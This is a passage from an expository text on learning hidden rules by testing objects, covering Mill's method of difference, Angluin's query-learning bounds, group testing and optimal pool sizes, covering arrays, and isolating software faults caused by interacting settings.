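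The two cases match because "at least one of these is on" is false exactly when "all of these are off" is true. Swapping on with off and success with failure therefore turns an OR rule into an AND rule. Bshouty (2017) calls the result the dual in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*. The table shows it for two colours (red and blue), two shapes (square and circle) and two textures. Changing the texture never affects the outcome.

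| Starting object | Under "red and square" | Single changes that flip the outcome | Under "red or square" | Single changes that flip the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth red square | Success | 2 | Success | 0 |
| Smooth red circle | Failure | 1 | Success | 1 |
| Smooth blue square | Failure | 1 | Success | 1 |
| Smooth blue circle | Failure | 0 | Failure | 2 |

A person who suspects several foods of causing a rash faces an OR rule, since any one of them might be enough. Leaving out one food at a time may never clear the rash. A better test is to cut out all the suspected foods until the rash clears and then bring them back one at a time.

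The symmetry is imperfect when attributes have more than two values. A successful object already contains every feature that an AND rule requires, so $n$ tests are enough however many colours there are. But an OR rule may include features that the failed object doesn't have, and the learner has to try each of them. If the blue circle fails in the game with three colours and three shapes, the learner has four features left to try: red, green, square and triangle.

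### Mill's method of difference

Comparing two cases that differ in one respect is a much older idea than expected information gain. In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill called it the method of difference and made it one of the basic methods of experimental science. The chapter *Of the Four Methods of Experimental Inquiry* pairs it with the method of agreement, which compares different cases in which the same thing happens to find what they share.

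The philosopher J. L. Mackie illustrates the method of difference with two identical pieces of iron. A smith heats and hammers both in the same way but dips only one in water, and that one turns out harder. The dipping caused the extra hardness, or was at least an essential part of the cause.

Observing two pieces of iron doesn't by itself justify a conclusion about iron in general. Mackie (1967), in *Mill's Methods of Induction*, argues that the inference needs a further premise, that the outcome has some necessary and sufficient condition and that this condition lies within a limited range of possible causes. The two cases can then eliminate candidates, because a feature that the success lacks can't be necessary and a feature that the failure has can't be sufficient. If the rule is a single feature, and the smooth red square fits the rule but the smooth blue square doesn't, only "red" remains.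 With the added premise, the argument is deductively valid, so any doubt about the conclusion is doubt about the premise.

If the premise allows more kinds of rule, we can conclude less from the same two objects. Mackie works through eight versions of the premise, and four of them apply to the coloured shapes as follows.

| Rules the learner allows | What the two objects prove | Example of a rule still possible |
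|---|---|---|
| Single features | The rule is "red" | "red" |
| Also conjunctions | The rule requires red, perhaps along with smooth or square | "red and square" |
| Single features and disjunctions | Red is enough, and features that the smooth blue square lacks may be enough too | "red or circle" |
| Any mixture of AND and OR | Red is a necessary part of some combination that is enough | "(red and square) or (green and circle)" |

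The conclusion gets weaker with each row, but two objects are always enough to reach one. The method of agreement can require many more objects. Under the most permissive premise, proving that a feature is sufficient takes a success for every possible combination of the other candidates, or 1,024 successes if there are ten others.

A single change is also harder to interpret when the rule might exclude a feature. Changing red to blue removes one feature and adds another, so if the red object fits the rule and the blue one doesn't, the rule could be "red" or "anything but blue". Testing a green object would distinguish these two rules, because green fits only the second. Mackie treats features that change together as a cluster and concludes only that the cause lies somewhere inside it.

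Critics have objected that no two real cases differ in only one respect. Mackie replies that only differences that might be relevant count, and that background knowledge usually leaves few of these. When litmus paper turns red just after someone dips it in a liquid, little else nearby has changed that could explain it. If a second piece also turns red when dipped, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation. If the list of possible causes is wrong, the results will probably contradict each other eventually, and the investigator will have to consider other causes.

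This last part of the reply is weaker than the rest, because contradictions appear only if the hidden factor sometimes varies separately from the one under test. If every red object on the table were also slightly heavier, and weight decided the reward, no test of colour would ever contradict the colour rule. The learner would have a rule that predicts every result on that table but fails on another. Mackie doesn't see such cases as a serious problem. In his view, someone who finds that drinking wine causes intoxication has found a real causal law, even if later experiments are needed to show which component of the wine is responsible.

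**Some causes work only together.** The dipped iron might not have hardened without the fire and the hammering. So Mill claimed only that the differing factor is the cause or an indispensable part of it. A learner who begins with a success can find the other parts by removing them in turn, as the $n$ single changes do.

Mill recognised that the objection is much harder to answer without a success to start from. Nobody could have deduced from experiments on hydrogen and oxygen separately that together they make water. Someone had to try the combination, and Mill thought that such discoveries usually come by accident or by gradually trying different combinations. When a compound can be broken down again, as water can, chemists can start with the compound and take it apart. In the terms used for the games, they can skip the search phase and go straight to isolation.

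The same effect may have different causes on different occasions, which undermines the method of agreement. If a rough red square and a smooth red circle both fit the hidden rule, they share only the color red, yet the rule could be "square or circle". Mill argued that the method of difference avoids this problem because if removing a factor removes the effect, that factor was needed in that instance, whatever produces the effect elsewhere, and no extra observations are necessary.

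If changing one feature changes the outcome, that feature matters, but an unchanged outcome doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant. Mill's chapter on the four methods includes the principle that anything we can remove without losing the effect has no causal connection with it. A red square under the rule "red or square" is a counterexample. Changing its colour leaves a square, and changing its shape leaves something red, so the object fits the rule either way. A learner who trusted Mill's principle would wrongly conclude that neither colour nor shape matters.

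A changed outcome is therefore stronger evidence than an unchanged one. If changing one attribute changes the outcome, that attribute is relevant under any rule. Bshouty defines a variable as relevant if changing it alone changes the outcome in at least one case. If the outcome stays the same, the learner can conclude that the attribute is irrelevant only if they know the rule is a conjunction or have another reason to exclude backup causes.

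### How many tests are enough after one success?

To deal with backup causes, the learner can keep a change that still succeeds and make the next change to that object, instead of always going back to the original. Suppose the rule is "(red and square) or (smooth and large)" and the learner has found that the large smooth red square succeeds. Changing any one of its four features leaves one of the two pairs intact, so a learner who goes back to the original each time sees four successes and can't tell which features matter.

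Kanade's *Learning with Membership and Equivalence Queries* describes a method that keeps every harmless change. Starting with a large smooth red square, the learner changes red to blue and still gets the reward, so the object stays blue. Changing square to circle is also harmless, which leaves a large smooth blue circle. The learner then loses the reward by changing smooth to rough, restores smooth, and finds that changing large to small loses the reward too. After these four tests, the learner has isolated "smooth and large". If the learner had started with texture and size, the same method would have isolated "red and square".

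One pass through the features is enough, provided that removing a feature never makes an object start to fit the rule. A feature that was necessary when the object had many others is still necessary when it has fewer, so the learner never needs to test it again.

The classic statement of this result is in Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a particular item belongs to an unknown set, which is the same as testing one object. Angluin considered rules made of alternative combinations of switches, where a test succeeds if all the switches in any one combination are on. Starting from a success, the learner can reduce it to one of these combinations with at most $n$ queries. If the rule is a single conjunction, the learner then knows the whole rule. In the worst case, no method can do this in fewer than $n$ queries, because one success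 with all $n$ switches on leaves $2^n$ possible conjunctions and each answer is only a yes or a no.

To find the other combinations, the learner needs a new success that the known ones don't explain. Angluin assumes the learner can propose a complete rule to a teacher, who either confirms it or returns an object on which it is wrong. Finding all $m$ combinations takes at most $m+1$ proposals and $mn$ membership queries. Kanade regards this teacher as something of a mathematical convenience, since an expert who can label examples may not be able to check a whole rule. Angluin suggests checking the proposed rule against randomly drawn objects instead, which gives a rule that is probably almost right.

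The guarantee holds only if the learner starts with a success. Suppose the rule fixes the position of all $n$ switches, so that only one of the $2^n$ settings succeeds. Each failed test eliminates only the setting just tried, and Angluin shows that finding the rule can therefore take $2^n - 1$ tests in the worst case. With ten switches, that is 1,023 tests, while a learner who already has one success needs at most ten to identify any conjunction.

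## When is it better to change several features at once?

Changing one attribute at a time is ideal when the learner expects about half of the attributes to matter. Often far fewer do, as in the fuse box where one of 20 switches controls the bedroom light, and the learner can then do better by changing many at once. The best number to change depends on the problem's *sparsity*, meaning how small a share of the attributes is relevant.

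### The same problem as pooled blood tests

During the Second World War, the United States had to screen large numbers of recruits for syphilis. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group, and if the result is positive, the laboratory tests each man separately. The study of such schemes became known as *group testing*.

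A learner who has one success and is looking for a conjunction faces the same problem. The relevant attributes correspond to the infected men, and changing a set of attributes corresponds to pooling blood from a group of men. The learner loses the reward exactly when at least one changed attribute is relevant, just as a pool tests positive when at least one man in it is infected. Bshouty formally states that finding up to $d$ sick soldiers is the same task as identifying a hidden conjunction of up to $d$ variables. Eighty years of group testing results therefore apply directly to the isolation phase.

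### How many attributes to change

Let each attribute be relevant with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the learner changes $m$ of them, the object keeps its reward with probability $(1-p)^m$, so the expected gain is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(m) = H\big((1-p)^m\big)$$

If each feature independently has probability $p$ of mattering, a test that changes $m$ features is expected to give the most information when $(1-p)^m$, the probability that none of them matters, is as close to 1/2 as possible. For small $p$, that means changing about $0.69/p$ features. When $p = 0.1$, the probability is exactly 1/2 at $m \approx 6.6$. Changing six features gives 0.997 bits on average and changing seven gives 0.999, while changing one gives only 0.469.

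Binary entropy is symmetric around 1/2, so adding another attribute to the group helps only if $(1-p)^m + (1-p)^{m+1}$ is greater than 1. The best $m$ is the smallest for which this sum is 1 or less. Aldridge's formula in *Rates of Adaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime* (2019) gives the same group size, but he derives it by minimising the average length of a complete plan. In that plan, a learner who loses the reward keeps splitting the group until one relevant attribute is left.

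The table shows the best group size at several levels of sparsity. The last two columns compare the average number of tests per 100 attributes under Aldridge's plan, calculated for a long list of attributes, with Dorfman's published figures for two-stage pooling.

| Chance that an attribute is relevant | Best number to change | Chance of keeping the reward | Bits from a single change | Tests per 100 attributes, splitting | Tests per 100 attributes, Dorfman |
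|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 100 | no saving |
| 30% | 2 | 0.49 | 0.881 | 89 | 99 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.51 | 0.722 | 73 | 82 |
| 10% | 7 | 0.48 | 0.469 | 47 | 59 |
| 5% | 14 | 0.49 | 0.286 | 29 | 43 |
| 1% | 69 | 0.50 | 0.081 | 8 | 20 |

When infection is rare, Dorfman's best groups are much smaller than the ones in the table. If 1% of people are infected, his best group has 11 members and tests negative about nine times out of ten. His scheme tests each member of a positive group separately, so a group of 69, which would test positive half the time, would require far too many tests. Aiming for an even chance of losing the reward makes sense only for a learner who can follow up a loss efficiently.

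### Where one change becomes as good as two

Changing two attributes gains exactly as much as changing one when the two chances of success, $1-p$ and $(1-p)^2$, add up to 1. With $q = 1-p$, this gives

$$q + q^2 = 1, \qquad q = \frac{\sqrt5 - 1}{2} \approx 0.618, \qquad p = \frac{3-\sqrt5}{2} \approx 0.382$$

At this value of $p$, either test yields 0.959 bits. A single change is more informative when $p$ is higher, and a double change is more informative when $p$ is lower.

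That comparison looks only one test ahead, and greedy choice can go wrong over a whole plan. For two attributes we can check the whole plan by hand. The learner changes both at once. If the reward survives, neither matters and one test was enough. If it disappears, the learner changes only the first attribute. Keeping the reward this time means that the second attribute must be the relevant one, for a total of two tests. Losing it means that the first is relevant, and the second needs a test of its own, for a total of three. The average is

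$$q^2 \cdot 1 + qp \cdot 2 + p \cdot 3 = 3 - q - q^2$$

Testing the attributes separately takes two tests, so the joint plan takes fewer tests on average exactly when $q + q^2$ is greater than 1, the same condition as before. The joint plan averages 1.29 tests at $p = 0.1$. At $p = 0.5$ it averages 2.25, as in the earlier example with colour and shape.

*Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (2016) credits this plan to the mathematician Peter Ungar and shows why no other plan needs fewer questions on average for two attributes when $p$ is below 0.382. There are four possible answers (neither attribute, either one alone, or both), and Huffman's method from coding theory gives the lowest average number of yes-or-no questions that can tell them apart. That minimum is $3 - q - q^2$, the same as the plan's average. With three or more attributes, the comparison with Huffman's method generally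 fails because the learner can't ask some of its questions by changing any set of attributes.

Ungar's main result, from 1960, covers any number of attributes. As Malinovsky and Albert (2021) report it in *Nested Group Testing Procedures for Screening*, testing one at a time needs the fewest tests on average when relevant attributes are common enough that $p$ is above 0.382, even compared with plans that choose later tests based on earlier results. When $p$ is below 0.382, some other plan needs fewer tests on average.

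Below the threshold, the best plan for a general number of attributes is unknown, according to *The Optimality of a Nested Generalized Pairwise Group Testing Procedure* (2025). Aldridge's plan is the best of the nested plans, in which a learner who has lost the reward tests only within the group responsible until one relevant attribute turns up. Little room for improvement remains, because for any $p$ up to 1/2, the plan's average number of tests is less than 5% above $nH(p)$, the number of bits the learner has to find out about $n$ attributes.

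A learner may also think some attributes are more likely to matter than others. *Conjectures on Optimal Nested Generalized Group Testing Algorithm* (2018) notes that if every attribute's chance of mattering is above 38.2%, testing one at a time is still best, however much the chances differ. When some chances are above 38.2% and others are below, a theorem by Yao and Hwang identifies some attributes that the learner can safely test alone. For example, if the least likely attribute has a 10% chance, any attribute with a chance above 8/9 qualifies. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With chances of 10%, 20% and 80%, the best plan tests the third attribute alone, even though 80% is below 8/9.

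### One relevant attribute among twenty

The saving is easiest to see when the learner knows that exactly one attribute matters. Suppose an object with 20 attributes has brought a reward, and the learner changes ten of them. If the reward disappears, the relevant attribute is among those ten, and if it stays, the attribute is among the other ten. Each result leaves ten candidates, and the next test leaves five. Five can't be split evenly, so the learner then needs two or three more tests. The total is four tests for 12 of the 20 attributes and five for the other eight, an average of 4.4. The initial uncertainty sets a lower limit of $\log_2 20$, or 4.32, on this average.

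With 20 attributes, changing one at a time takes 10.45 tests on average and 19 at worst. Each early test has about a 1 in 20 chance of finding the attribute that matters, and otherwise rules out only one candidate. Halving, which changes half the remaining candidates at once, gains a larger advantage as attributes are added, because it needs only one more test each time their number doubles. With 1,000 attributes, halving takes about ten tests, while changing one at a time takes about 500 on average.

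### When several attributes are relevant

Halving needs some care when more than one attribute may matter, because losing the reward after changing one half no longer shows that the other half is irrelevant. The table shows how a learner tests 16 attributes in groups of four. The 3rd and 10th are relevant, but the learner doesn't know how many matter.

| Test | Attributes changed | Reward | What the learner concludes |
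|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Lost | At least one of the four is relevant |
| 2 | 1, 2 | Kept | 1 and 2 are irrelevant, so 3 or 4 is relevant |
| 3 | 3 | Lost | 3 is relevant, and 4 is still open |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Kept | All four are irrelevant |
| 5 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | Lost | At least one of the four is relevant |
| 6 | 8, 9 | Kept | 8 and 9 are irrelevant, so 10 or 11 is relevant |
| 7 | 10 | Lost | 10 is relevant, and 11 is still open |
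| 8 | 11, 12, 13, 14 | Kept | All four are irrelevant |
| 9 | 15, 16 | Kept | Both are irrelevant |

This took nine tests instead of 16. After the third test, the learner returns attribute 4 to the untested group. It had been a possible cause of the first object's lost reward, but attribute 3 now fully explains that loss, so the chance that attribute 4 matters falls back to $p$. From then on, the learner keeps attribute 3 as it was in the original object, since changing it would make every later test uninformative.

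If $k$ of $n$ attributes are relevant, there are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible sets of them. Since no test gives more than one bit, a learner who wants to be certain needs at least

$$\log_2 \binom{n}{k}$$

tests in the worst case. For two relevant attributes among 16, there are 120 possible pairs and the bound is 6.9, so no plan can guarantee to finish in fewer than seven tests.

How close a learner can get to this bound depends on the size of the first group. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026), the second edition of a survey of the field, compares two ways of starting. A learner could begin every round by changing all the attributes still in question, then halve the group repeatedly to find one relevant attribute. This takes about $k\log_2 n$ tests. It is wasteful because the opening tests of most rounds are almost certain to lose the reward. Generalised binary splitting,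 developed by Hwang, another pioneer of group testing, reduces this waste. In the survey's simple version, the learner divides the attributes into $k$ groups of $n/k$, so that each group contains one relevant attribute on average, and halves within each group. The total falls to about $k\log_2(n/k)$ plus a small multiple of $k$. When relevant attributes are rare, this matches the lower bound to leading order.

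If five of 100 attributes are relevant, there are about 75 million possible sets of five, so the learner needs at least 27 tests to be certain. Working in five groups of 20 takes at most 35 tests: up to six to find each relevant attribute, and one per group to confirm that nothing else in it matters. Changing one attribute at a time can take 99 tests.

### If the learner must choose every test in advance

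Halving requires seeing each result before choosing the next test, so it doesn't work for an experimenter who has to send off a batch of samples together. If exactly one attribute is relevant, choosing all the tests in advance takes only slightly more of them. The learner numbers the 20 attributes in binary, using five digits, and prepares five objects. The first object changes every attribute whose number has a 1 in the first place, the second does the same for the second place, and so on. The reward is lost only for the objects that match a 1 in the relevant attribute's number, so the results together give that number. This takes five tests, compared with an average of 4.4 for halving.

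The code fails if two attributes are relevant, because different pairs can produce the same pattern. Attributes 1 and 2 (00001 and 00010) together produce 00011, and so do attributes 1 and 3. Every test that changes attribute 1 or 3 also changes other attributes that might explain the lost reward.

*Individual Testing is Optimal for Nonadaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime* (Aldridge, 2018) proves that this difficulty is general. Suppose each of $n$ attributes is relevant with a fixed probability $p$, and the learner chooses all the tests beforehand. With fewer than $n$ tests, the chance of getting the set of relevant attributes wrong stays above a positive level that depends on $p$ but not on $n$. However small $p$ is, the learner can avoid this only by testing every attribute separately.

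The proof uses the idea of a disguised attribute, one that never changes without another relevant attribute changing too. Every test that changes it loses the reward whether or not it matters, so the learner can only guess. If each attribute is relevant with probability $p$, a test that changes $w$ attributes disguises a given one of them with probability $1-(1-p)^{w-1}$. This is 0.47 when $p$ is 0.1 and each test changes seven attributes. If each attribute is in three such tests, the chance that it is disguised in all three is at least $0.47^3$, or about 10%. Aldridge showed that any plan with fewer than $n$ tests for $n$ attributes leaves some attribute with a chance of being disguised that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

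How much this matters depends on whether the learner needs a perfect answer. The plan in the example uses only 43 tests per 100 attributes and leaves at least ten or so in disguise. If the learner guesses that these are all irrelevant, each guess is right nine times out of ten, so the learner would make about one mistake per 100 attributes. Aldridge warned that the error might be very small in practice when $p$ is below 0.1. But for long lists, later work reviewed by Aldridge and colleagues shows that if the number of tests is below $n$ by any fixed percentage, the chance of at least one mistake approaches certainty as $n$ grows. A learner who can tolerate a few mistakes can still save many tests.

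The theorem also assumes that the share of relevant attributes stays constant as the list gets longer. If the number of relevant attributes, $k$, grows more slowly than about $n^{0.4}$, where $n$ is the length of the list, a plan fixed in advance can almost certainly find them all with close to $\log_2\binom{n}{k}$ tests. Adaptive testing then has little advantage.

The survey's 2026 edition gives the current state of the thresholds for a constant share of relevant attributes.

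| What the learner knows and wants | One at a time is best | One at a time is not best |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts, knows only the chance $p$, wants a low average | $p \ge 0.382$ | $p < 0.382$ |
| Adapts, knows the exact number $k$, wants a low worst case | $k/n \ge 0.369$ | $k/n < 1/3$ |
| Chooses every test in advance, wants a perfect answer | Any share | Never |

The middle row has a gap between 1/3 and 0.369. A learner who tests attributes in pairs either clears two irrelevant attributes with one test or finds one relevant attribute with two tests. In the worst case, this takes $(n-k)/2 + 2k$ tests, which is less than $n$ only when $k$ is below $n/3$. Hu, Hwang and Wang conjectured in 1981 that no other plan has a higher cut-off. *On the Cut-off Point for Combinatorial Group Testing* (1999) proved some results that support the conjecture, but the survey still lists it as open.

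### Few relevant attributes under any kind of rule

If the learner has a failure as well as a success, halving works even when the rule isn't a conjunction. Suppose a successful object and a failed one differ in all 16 attributes. The learner builds an object with eight features from the success and eight from the failure. If it succeeds, it differs from the failed object in only eight attributes, and if it fails, it differs from the successful one in only eight. Repeating this leaves four differences, then two, then one. After four tests, the learner has a success and a failure that differ in a single attribute, which is the kind of pair that Mill's method of difference requires. That attribute must be relevant if the rule has no exceptions.

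This finds one relevant attribute. Learning the whole rule takes more tests, but the number of irrelevant attributes still has only a mild effect. Damaschke (2000), in *Adaptive Versus Nonadaptive Attribute-Efficient Learning*, studied arbitrary rules that depend on at most $r$ of $n$ switches. An adaptive learner needs on the order of $r2^r\log n$ tests. Going from 30 switches to 900 only doubles $\log n$, while each additional relevant switch more than doubles the total. For two relevant switches, Damaschke's method takes roughly $2.275\log_2 n$ tests, close to the lower limit of $2\log_2 n$.

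The factor $2^r$ is the number of ways to set $r$ switches. Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, explain it with an adversary who answers "failure" to every test. If the learner hasn't tried some combination of positions for some group of $r$ switches, the rule could be a conjunction requiring that combination, or nothing might ever succeed. To distinguish these possibilities, the learner has to try every combination for every group of $r$ switches, which takes at least on the order of $2^r\log n$ tests. One known success would remove the factor if the rule had to be a conjunction, but not if the rule can take any form, because every test might succeed except those with one untried combination.

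Adapting each test to earlier results helps most when turning a switch on can never lose the reward. For such rules, Damaschke showed that if $r$ of $n$ switches are relevant, an adaptive learner needs on the order of $2^r + r\log n$ tests, while a plan fixed in advance needs at least on the order of $2^r\log n$. With five relevant switches among 1,000, these come to about 82 and 320 tests, ignoring constant factors.

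### Choosing the number in practice

When a learner has one successful example, the hidden rule is a conjunction and tests never err, the theory reduces to a short procedure. The learner first estimates what share of the attributes matters. If it is more than about two in five, the learner changes one attribute at a time. If it is less, the learner changes about 0.7 divided by that share at once, which is about seven attributes when one in ten matters. If the reward still appears, the learner sets all of the changed attributes aside as irrelevant. If it disappears, the learner keeps halving the group until one relevant attribute is left, then returns the unresolved ones to the pool.

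The estimate of how many attributes matter can be rough. When one in ten matters, changing four to 12 attributes at once gains at least 0.85 bits, nearly twice as much as a single change. A large error loses more information. If four in ten matter, changing seven attributes gains only 0.18 bits, because the reward almost always disappears, while a single change would gain 0.97. A learner who keeps losing the reward with large groups should therefore raise the estimate and switch to smaller ones. Psychologists have used boxes of switches to test whether people adjust to sparsity in this way.

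## Why is a conjunction harder to find than a single feature?

All these ways of isolating the relevant attributes start from a successful object. When the rule is a conjunction, finding the first one can take far longer than everything that follows. Conjunctions might also be slow to find because there are more of them to choose between, and because it might take more tests to work out which features of a successful object matter. We can measure the effect of each of these three possible reasons in a bigger version of the game.

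### Counting the cost

Suppose the objects have three attributes with ten values each. If a single feature decides the reward, there are 30 possible rules. If a pair of features decides it, there are 300, because there are three ways to choose two attributes and 100 pairs of values for each choice. The table also includes rules that require all three features.

| | Single feature | Pair | All three features |
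|---|---|---|---|
| Possible rules | 30 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Uncertainty at the start, in bits | 4.91 | 8.23 | 9.97 |
| Chance that the first test succeeds | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |
| Expected gain of the first test, in bits | 0.469 | 0.081 | 0.011 |
| Average tests up to the first success | 5.5 | 50.5 | 500.5 |
| Average tests to isolate the rule after that | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 |

Going from single features to pairs adds only 3.3 bits of uncertainty, which would take three or four more tests to resolve if every test gave a full bit of information. Isolating the rule takes no extra tests, because a successful object leaves three candidates in both cases. The whole difference comes from the search for a successful object, which takes 45 more tests on average.

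Success is usually rare when the list of possible rules is long, but either can occur without the other. Suppose the objects have 30 attributes with ten values each and a single feature decides the reward. There are again 300 possible rules, but each object fits 30 of them, so the first test succeeds one time in ten. The learner needs about 5.5 tests to find a success and about five more to isolate the feature by repeatedly halving the list of remaining candidates, or roughly ten in total, compared with 52 for the 300 pairs. Conversely, a rule that combines one of ten colours with one of ten shapes has only 100 possibilities, yet the first success takes 50.5 tests on average.

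OR rules make the same point. With three attributes of ten values, there are 300 rules of the form "red or square", exactly as many as there are pairs. But an object fits such a rule 19% of the time, and a learner who uses entirely new features in every test needs only 3.85 tests on average to see a success. (Isolation then takes longer, because the successful object may contain only one of the two features.)

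In general, if a conjunction requires $k$ features and each attribute has $v$ equally likely values, a randomly chosen object succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = v^{-k}$$

This formula doesn't include the total number of attributes, because irrelevant attributes don't change a random object's chance of success, though they do lengthen the isolation phase. Each further required feature divides that chance by $v$. With two-valued attributes, a random object satisfies a two-feature conjunction one time in four and the first test gains 0.811 bits, so the disadvantage is small. With ten-valued attributes, a random object satisfies a five-feature conjunction one time in 100,000.

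### The worst case without a success

A rule that fixes the position of all $n$ switches can take $2^n - 1$ tests to find. Angluin proves this by imagining an opponent who hasn't yet chosen a rule and answers "failure" as long as at least two settings remain untried, so any untried setting could still be the right one.

More powerful questions don't necessarily help. Even if the learner can also propose complete rules to a teacher, the opponent can answer so that each question eliminates only one candidate. A *superset query*, which asks whether a proposed set contains every successful object, does help. If the set doesn't, the teacher must show a successful object that it leaves out. Only one setting succeeds under this kind of rule, so one such answer ends the search.

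Caulfield and Seshia (2019), in *Modularity in Query-Based Concept Learning*, extend the result to rules made of independent parts, where an object succeeds only if every part is acceptable. If finding the right value for one part takes up to $m$ tests, finding the right values for $k$ parts together can take $(m+1)^k - 1$. For example, if a lock has three dials of ten digits each, finding the right digit on one dial would take at most nine tries if that dial could be tested alone, but finding the only combination that opens the lock can take 999.

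Suppose instead that each dial may accept several digits, and the learner already knows one combination that opens the lock. The learner can keep two dials at their working digits and try the other nine digits on the third. Doing this for each dial takes 27 tests and shows every digit that each dial accepts. As Caulfield and Seshia point out, a failure shows which part was wrong only if the learner knows that all the others were right.

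Someone who only wants to predict results has a much easier task, because a rule that is probably almost right is good enough. If a series of randomly drawn settings all fail, the learner can pick any untried setting and guess that it is the only one that works. With ten switches, this guess will probably be wrong, but it will give the wrong prediction for only two of the 1,024 settings, the guessed one and the one that works.

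### Covering every combination

When success is rare, the learner should put as many untried combinations as possible into each test. The table below shows how to do this for the pairs in Game 2. Each cell represents one object and gives its texture.

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | smooth | rough | striped |
| **Blue** | rough | striped | smooth |
| **Green** | striped | smooth | rough |

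This is the Latin square described earlier. Whatever pair the rule requires, one of these nine objects will succeed.

The same construction works with ten values. The learner numbers the colours, shapes and textures from 0 to 9 and gives each combination of colour and shape the texture whose number is the last digit of their sum. The resulting 100 objects contain all 300 pairs, which is why the average is 50.5 tests.

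A *covering array* extends the idea to more attributes and larger combinations. It is a list of tests in which, for any $k$ attributes, every combination of their values occurs at least once. The number $k$ is the array's strength. The list needs at least $v^k$ tests, because $k$ attributes with $v$ values each have $v^k$ combinations. According to *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (2016), the shortest possible list grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes when $v$ and $k$ stay fixed.

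*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives figures for a device with 20 inputs and ten values per input, which has $10^{20}$ possible settings. Covering all pairs of values takes at least 100 tests, and one program does it with 180. Covering all combinations of four values takes at least 10,000 tests, and more realistically about 20,000. Going from three attributes to 20 therefore less than doubles the number of tests needed to find a pair, while going from two required features to four multiplies it by about 100.

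A learner who can accept a small risk of missing the rule needs fewer tests. Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues (2016) proved in *Partial Covering Arrays* that lists of tests can be significantly shorter if they leave out some combinations of values or skip a small share of the possible groups of attributes.

A covering array guarantees a success, but it doesn't always show which combination was responsible. Any success in the Latin square leaves three possible pairs. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) studies arrays that meet a stronger condition, under which different sets of responsible combinations produce different patterns of results. This condition is useful to someone who must choose every test in advance. A learner who can choose tests one by one can use a plain covering array and then isolate the combination in a few more tests.

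### When the search is free

The learner can produce a success at once if each attribute is a part that an object can have or lack, and the rule only ever requires parts to be present. An object with all the parts satisfies every possible conjunction. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes this case for switches. The learner starts with everything on and goes straight to the isolation phase.

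With ten switches, there are 1,024 rules of this kind, one for each set of switches that might have to be on. There are also 1,024 rules that fix the position of all ten switches. A learner starts with 10 bits of uncertainty in either case, but needs ten tests to find a rule of the first kind and may need 1,023 to find one of the second. The number of rules is the same for both kinds, so it can't explain the difference.

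The method fails when values exclude each other. No object can be red, blue and green all over, so no object can satisfy every possible colour requirement. The method also fails if the rule may require something to be absent, as in "with yeast and without salt", because nothing can be both present and absent. Bshouty calls a conjunction *monotone* if it never requires anything to be absent, and treats monotone and non-monotone conjunctions as separate classes of rule.

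Many problems combine both kinds of attribute. Suppose a cook wants to reproduce a dish and suspects that it needs some of five spices and one of ten oven temperatures. If extra spices do no harm, the cook can put in all five and has only ten temperatures to try, however many of the spices the dish needs. Once the dish comes out right, the cook can remove the spices one at a time to find out which are needed.

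### Software faults that need several settings

Software testers often have to find conjunctions of settings, each of which can have only one value at a time. A program may have dozens of settings and go wrong only when two or more of them have particular values. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a microwave oven that malfunctions when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes. The tester is looking for the malfunction, so here a malfunction counts as a success and a run without problems counts as a failure.

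How long the search takes depends mainly on how many settings have to coincide. Kuhn, of the US standards agency NIST, and colleagues report on 15 years of software-related recalls of medical devices. Of the 342 recalls, 109 were described in enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the fault. Testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of these faults, and none needed more than four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented malfunctions, and none needed more than six.

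Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six studies in which the largest number of values that had to combine to cause a failure was between four and six. One of them, on an aircraft collision warning system, used faults that researchers had planted. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing all combinations of four to six values can be nearly as good as testing everything.

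These totals make the pattern look more reliable than it is. In planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, testing pairs of values exposed more than 80% of some types of bug but only about half of others. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) studied train-control software and found that even testing all combinations of four values might not give reasonable assurance. Such programs depend on timing and continuous quantities, which are hard to capture in a list of settings. Kuhn and colleagues had warned that their approach might not work as well for real-time software.

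The records may also be biased towards simple faults. A fault that needs six particular settings shows up rarely, so users may never trigger or report it. If long use gradually exposed such faults, released products should have more complicated recorded faults than products still in development. Kuhn and colleagues were surprised to find the opposite. But they could count only the medical recalls with clear descriptions, and a fault with few conditions is easier to describe.

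### From a malfunction to its cause

Once the tester finds a malfunction, they have a case that satisfies the hidden rule and can start the isolation phase. Two methods, OFOT ("one factor, one time") and FIC, change one setting of the malfunctioning run at a time. If the program then runs normally, the changed setting was part of the cause.

Zhang and Zhang (2011), in *Characterizing failure-causing parameter interactions by adaptive testing*, show that FIC needs at most $n$ tests for $n$ settings. A variant called FIC-BS uses binary search, and for a fault that involves $k$ settings it needs at most

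$$k\,(\lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 1) + 1$$

tests. For two settings out of 20, this limit is 13 tests, while the earlier search for the malfunction could take 180. For three settings out of 12, the limit is 16, so changing one setting at a time, which takes at most 12, has the better guarantee.

*Delta debugging* addresses a related problem, in which a large input such as a long file makes a program malfunction and the tester wants the smallest part that still does. The complete file already causes the malfunction, so the tester doesn't need to search for an input that does. The standard algorithm first tries to discard large pieces of the file. If every removal makes the malfunction disappear, it tries smaller pieces.

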